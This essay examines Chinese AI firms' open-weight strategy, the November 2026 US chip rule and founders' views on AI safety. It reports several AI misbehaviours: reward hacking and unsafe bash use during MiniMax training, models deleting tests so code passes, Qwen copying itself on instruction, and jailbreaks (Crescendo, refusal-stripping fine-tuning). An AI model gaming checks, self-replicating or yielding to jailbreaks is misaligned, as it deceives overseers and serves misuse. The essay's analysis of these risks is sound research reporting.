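The most obvious drawback of releasing a model openly is lost revenue. Suppose a company spends 1 dollar on computing to process a million words and charges 3 dollars, using the difference to pay for training. Another company can download the model, charge 1.50 dollars and still make a profit, because it has no training to pay for. The developer then has to cut its price or rely on customers who prefer to buy from the company that made the model.

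Rivals save money on research as well. Moonshot's engineers told The Wire China that K2 had relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. Lee said that building on other people's models greatly reduced 01.AI's development costs, and advised start-ups to do the same. Some of the warmest praise for open models therefore comes from companies that benefit when somebody else pays for the training. (A company also can't recall its weights if someone misuses them.)

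On a Beijing panel that ChinaTalk translated, ByteDance researcher Li Hang drew on a remark by the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum to offer a rule about which companies release their models. The best company will not release its model, and neither will the second-best if it wants to challenge the leader, but the third and fourth might, to gain some advantage. The rule explains a good deal, but Meta is hard to fit into it. Li listed Meta among the open companies, but Tunguz reports that it turned to closed development in 2025, when it was well behind the leaders.

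### How Yang Zhilin changed his position

In his Tencent News interview of February 2024, Yang largely agreed with Li. He said open models were behind closed ones and that this didn't look temporary. He thought it would be "most likely unreasonable" for a company with a leading model to release it, while a laggard might release its model because it was worth little anyway. He also doubted that outside developers could contribute much. Anyone could write and test an improvement to older open-source software, but testing a change to a large model takes computing power that most contributors don't have.

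Moonshot released K2 with open weights in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's open R1 model drew worldwide attention, and K2.5 followed in January 2026. These releases don't prove that Yang had changed his mind, because Moonshot was no longer the most talked-about Chinese AI company, and he had argued in 2024 that a company in that position had little to lose by opening its models.

His statements in March 2026 are better evidence. China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports his prediction that open models could dominate if they match closed ones, because more people would build on them. He expected competition to shift from models to "token factories", large computing centres that produce AI output, and he expected energy and infrastructure to decide who wins.

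The two positions differ on whether capable models will be scarce. If they are, a company that has one should keep it, but if they become common, it makes sense to give the model away and earn money from running it. The second theory is awkward for Moonshot because it favors whoever has the most chips, and by Lin's estimate the Americans have far more.

Kimi K3 was a harder test of Yang's commitment because Moonshot was openly releasing a model close to the best closed ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, told Fortune (2026) in July that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year". Under Li's rule, a company that close to the top should have started keeping its models closed.

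### The chip rule of November 2026

After K3, Fortune wrote that Washington might either loosen its controls on American companies so that they stayed ahead or try harder to hold back Chinese ones. Officials were already discussing how to stop distillation and make open models less appealing.

Earlier US controls limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese laboratory could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

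Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The estimate fits Moonshot's record, since K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. It is a worst case, because a licence requirement may still leave some access.

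A slower schedule would leave Kimi further behind between releases, even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a new Kimi model is four months behind the American leader at release. The lag would grow to ten months before the next model if releases came every six months, and to sixteen if they came every twelve. Other Chinese companies may release something in the meantime, unless they depend on the same rented chips.

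This is hard to reconcile with Yan's view that computing power is not the main obstacle, at least for Moonshot. It also makes Yang's relaxed forecast from February 2024 outdated, though that forecast covered only the next year or two.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are some months behind the best American models. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked two closed models highest, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. American companies are trying to catch up in open models. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an alternative to Chinese models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Tang's warning still applies because the American laboratories have stronger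 models they have not released.

The Chinese government could also restrict open release, and has reportedly considered limiting exports of advanced models. A company with a closed model could comply by refusing foreign customers, but a company that publishes its weights cannot control which countries download them. A strict limit would therefore force companies such as Moonshot to stop publishing their best models, and they would lose much of the foreign adoption and trust that made open release worthwhile.

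## What the founders say, and leave unsaid, about safety

No Chinese model builder talks about misuse, loss of control or alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) in the readily available Founder Park interviews. There are no transcripts of AGI Playground. Founder Park's own article on the March 2023 pause letter is the clearest sign of how it sees safety. There is a fair amount of evidence of what the model builders think, but it comes from other organisations' events.

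### Founder Park and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the letter. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. Founder Park agreed that people should take safety seriously but called the pause naive and unrealistic. It quoted an internet user who asked whether the signatories would also have halted production of the Ford Model A.

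Much of the article is about the signatures. Founder Park's staff submitted an invented name and the website accepted it, though they couldn't tell whether anyone would check it later. Yann LeCun denied reports that he had signed. Sam Altman's name appeared in a widely shared screenshot but was no longer on the list, and the total fell from 1,125 to 1,123 before publication. Founder Park pointed out that Elon Musk was planning a rival to ChatGPT and would benefit if OpenAI had to wait.

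These are good reasons to distrust the list, but they have little bearing on whether training stronger models was dangerous. The best argument in the article comes from Altman, who had said on a podcast that developers should release AI early and keep improving it, so that they would rarely face a problem they had only one chance to get right. That makes sense for mistakes a society can recover from, such as biased answers, but it helps much less with a mistake nobody can undo, which is what worried many of the signatories.

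### The silence at Apsara

At the 2024 Apsara roundtable, Zhang Peng of GeekPark asked roughly twenty questions about the pace of progress, o1, computing power, products and each company's plans. He did not ask about the risks of AI, and no guest brought them up, even though Zhu Jun hoped to see agents acting in the physical world, and perhaps the first AI innovators, within 18 months.

Two remarks in the Geopolitechs translation come close to discussing loss of control. In one, Yang Zhilin mentioned "the risk of hallucinations affecting the model's performance". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and for a company it is mainly a product fault. Loss of control means that a capable system pursues something its developers don't want and they can't stop it. Fixing hallucinations wouldn't prevent that, because accurate information would also help a system pursue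 the wrong goal.

Zhu's remark that open-ended tasks are hard to score is closer to the second problem. If a scoring rule leaves something out, training can produce a model that ignores it, and safety researchers see this as one of the main ways developers could lose control of a model. Zhu presented the difficulty only as an obstacle to progress. Yang also said that AI already outperformed many professional programmers, but Zhang did not ask what would happen to them.

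The three guests' silence about AI risk at Apsara is very weak evidence of what they believed, because nobody asked them about it directly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to be worried about AI risk or not. On a panel about technology and products, a worried founder might raise the subject 10 per cent of the time and an unworried one 2 per cent. Hearing nothing then lowers the observer's estimate that the founder is worried from 50 per cent to 48. The observer would learn more by hearing the founder respond to a direct question. If worried founders dodged it 20 per cent of the time and unworried ones 60 per cent, a dodge would lower the estimate from 50 per cent to 25.

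Zhu's silence about safety could be misleading, because he knew a great deal about how AI fails and the panel gave him no occasion to talk about it. Much of his research is on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misreads them. He has also served as chief scientist of RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off that sells AI security.

It is unclear whether AGI Playground has ever held a safety session. The Visit Singapore listing for 2026 doesn't mention one, but without the full programmes that proves little. Another Beijing conference, held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2023, gave particular attention to AI risks and ethics and included the safety advocate Stuart Russell among its speakers, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. But its guests were mostly scholars and practitioners, whereas entrepreneurs have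 an obvious reason to choose a talk on finding customers over one on loss of control.

### What Chinese developers say elsewhere

Olive Song, a senior researcher at MiniMax, spoke quite openly about safety when Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post asked her about it in January 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone* includes the full conversation. Song said that during reinforcement learning "the model tries its best to hack a lot of things". It used bash heavily, a tool for typing commands directly to a computer, and MiniMax's own developers pointed out that some of what it did was unsafe.

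Researchers call this reward hacking. A model asked to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or delete the tests, and a poorly designed scoring rule rewards both. Song said a model must not do dangerous things "just to achieve the final goal", and she named human alignment as a priority for the next versions. She was concerned with coding tools that people could trust at work, but she described the same fault that Zhu's remark pointed towards.

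She also explained how MiniMax decides that a model is ready. It has internal safety benchmarks, and it expands its testing and alignment work one or two weeks before a launch. MiniMax was releasing a version every month to month and a half, so this final stage took up a substantial share of each cycle, between about a sixth and a half. Two weeks is still a short time to discover unfamiliar behaviour.

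Song's answers show that a Chinese model company will let a researcher discuss unsafe behaviour in public, though they don't show what MiniMax's founder thinks, because she is an employee. The most likely reason the guests at Apsara didn't discuss safety is therefore that nobody asked, and both host and guests had reasons to keep the mood hopeful.

Yang did raise the larger danger at Zhipu's AGI-Next summit in January 2026. He said he had asked Kimi whether developers should continue despite the possible threat to humanity. Kimi answered that they should, because stopping would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang evidently agreed that the risk was worth taking, since he used the answer to support building many more versions of Kimi. He did not explain how he would reduce the risk.

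The strongest warning from a Chinese model company came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, who spoke in place of its founder at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that Chen expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years in which people and AI achieve more together. He said AI would begin to replace some jobs in five to ten years, and companies should act as "whistle-blowers" by telling society which jobs and skills were at risk. In ten to twenty years, he said, AI might replace enough labour to destabilise society, and companies would have to become "guardians" of human safety.

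Chen thought that earlier industrial revolutions were a poor guide because older machines were tools of human intelligence, while AI could become an independent intelligence that surpasses people. It might therefore not create enough new jobs to replace the old ones. Most of his warning was about work, and he did not describe how a company would protect anyone. His timetable also suits DeepSeek, because a company's duty during the honeymoon is to be an "evangelist" for the technology, and the harder duties come later. Still, he said all this on a stage moderated by the founder of Alibaba Cloud, so such remarks are possible even with a friendly host.

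Other Chinese business leaders have talked about safety since 2023. *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses 'See Eye to Eye'* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reported that the heads of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and the security company 360 discussed how to make AI safe and controllable in June of that year. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a speech about it may be about hackers, leaked data or forbidden content. Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, was more specific in October 2026, when he told TMTPost that losing control of AI was certain and unavoidable, and that AI does not need to be conscious to betray people. He sells security products, so fear of AI is good for his business.

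Researchers in China go further. Li Hang of ByteDance gave his rule about open release on a March 2024 panel in Beijing with the policy adviser Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang had heard that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes on safety. He asked whether AI developers should spend 10 or 15 per cent, since the technology "may also lead to human extinction". *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) reports that all three had just helped to draft an international statement on red lines for AI, one of which is that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

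The Communist Party has publicly raised AI safety itself, so fear of the government is a weak explanation for the founders' silence. In July 2024, two months before the Apsara panel, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). A founder might still worry that calling his own product dangerous would invite regulation.

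### What the companies have promised and tested

Written promises are better evidence of a company's priorities than remarks in a panel discussion. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three companies on the Apsara stage had signed.

The signatories promised to decide in advance when a severe risk would become intolerable and to publish their policies by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies, and none was Chinese. Zhipu may have had internal rules, but those would not have met its promise to publish. Its missed deadline is much stronger evidence that catastrophic risk was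 a low priority than anything the guests left out at Apsara.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed the safety commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, protect data and attack their own models to look for faults (red-teaming). These commitments are less demanding than the Seoul ones because they don't require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop.

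Regulation gives the companies a more immediate reason to test. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for developers of public chatbots to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Song said MiniMax's benchmarks cover both "sensitive safety" and "alignment safety", and the first probably includes this kind of content. Because the official test deals mostly with content, a model could pass it and still delete the tests that check its code in a programming task.

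Moonshot published a safety evaluation in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. Its researchers tried to obtain harmful answers in several ways, including a technique called Crescendo, in which a conversation begins innocently and becomes more harmful turn by turn. Disguising a request in a simple code rarely worked, but Crescendo worked more often, on K2 and the other open models they tested. The evaluation covered misuse and security but did not test whether K2 would deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

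Universities and research institutes do more of that work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcaster Nathan Labenz finds that Chinese safety papers closely parallel Western ones. In one of them, from December 2024, researchers at Fudan University told Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B to copy itself to another location on a computer, and it succeeded in nine of ten trials. The experiment shows that the model could copy itself when told to, but not whether it would try unprompted. Such copying crosses the red line only if nobody approved it.

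### Misuse of open weights

Publishing a model's weights has commercial advantages, but the developer loses most of its control over misuse. When Se asked about this, Song said that people can do things with an open model "that we can't control" and added, "I don't know how we fully handle that." She mentioned laws and shared moral standards as partial answers.

Many of a company's safeguards are outside the model. In the safety assessment that accompanied its R1 paper in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate and found that adding a separate filter made it considerably safer. Anyone who downloads R1 has to add their own filter, which a criminal won't do. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording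 meant to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. That gap is very large, although the centre is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the department that administers US chip controls.

Better refusals would only partly solve the problem, because users can retrain an open model. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that after retraining on a hundred harmful examples, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with about 80 per cent of the harmful requests they tried.

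On the Beijing panel, Xue argued that people who intend harm will find a way whether models are open or closed. That may be true of well-funded groups, but a model that saves months of expert work could also help people who would otherwise have given up. Zhang Hongjiang thought open models were easier to inspect and wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release, as Bit Wise reports. Testing only the original version of an open model would reveal little about what people could do with it a week later, so examiners would also need to retrain a copy to remove its refusals and then measure how much it helps with, say, a cyberattack.

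The size of a model like Kimi K3 offers some protection for now, because few criminals have the hardware to run it and a company that rents out access can filter requests. But developers keep getting similar abilities into smaller models, which are much easier to run in private.
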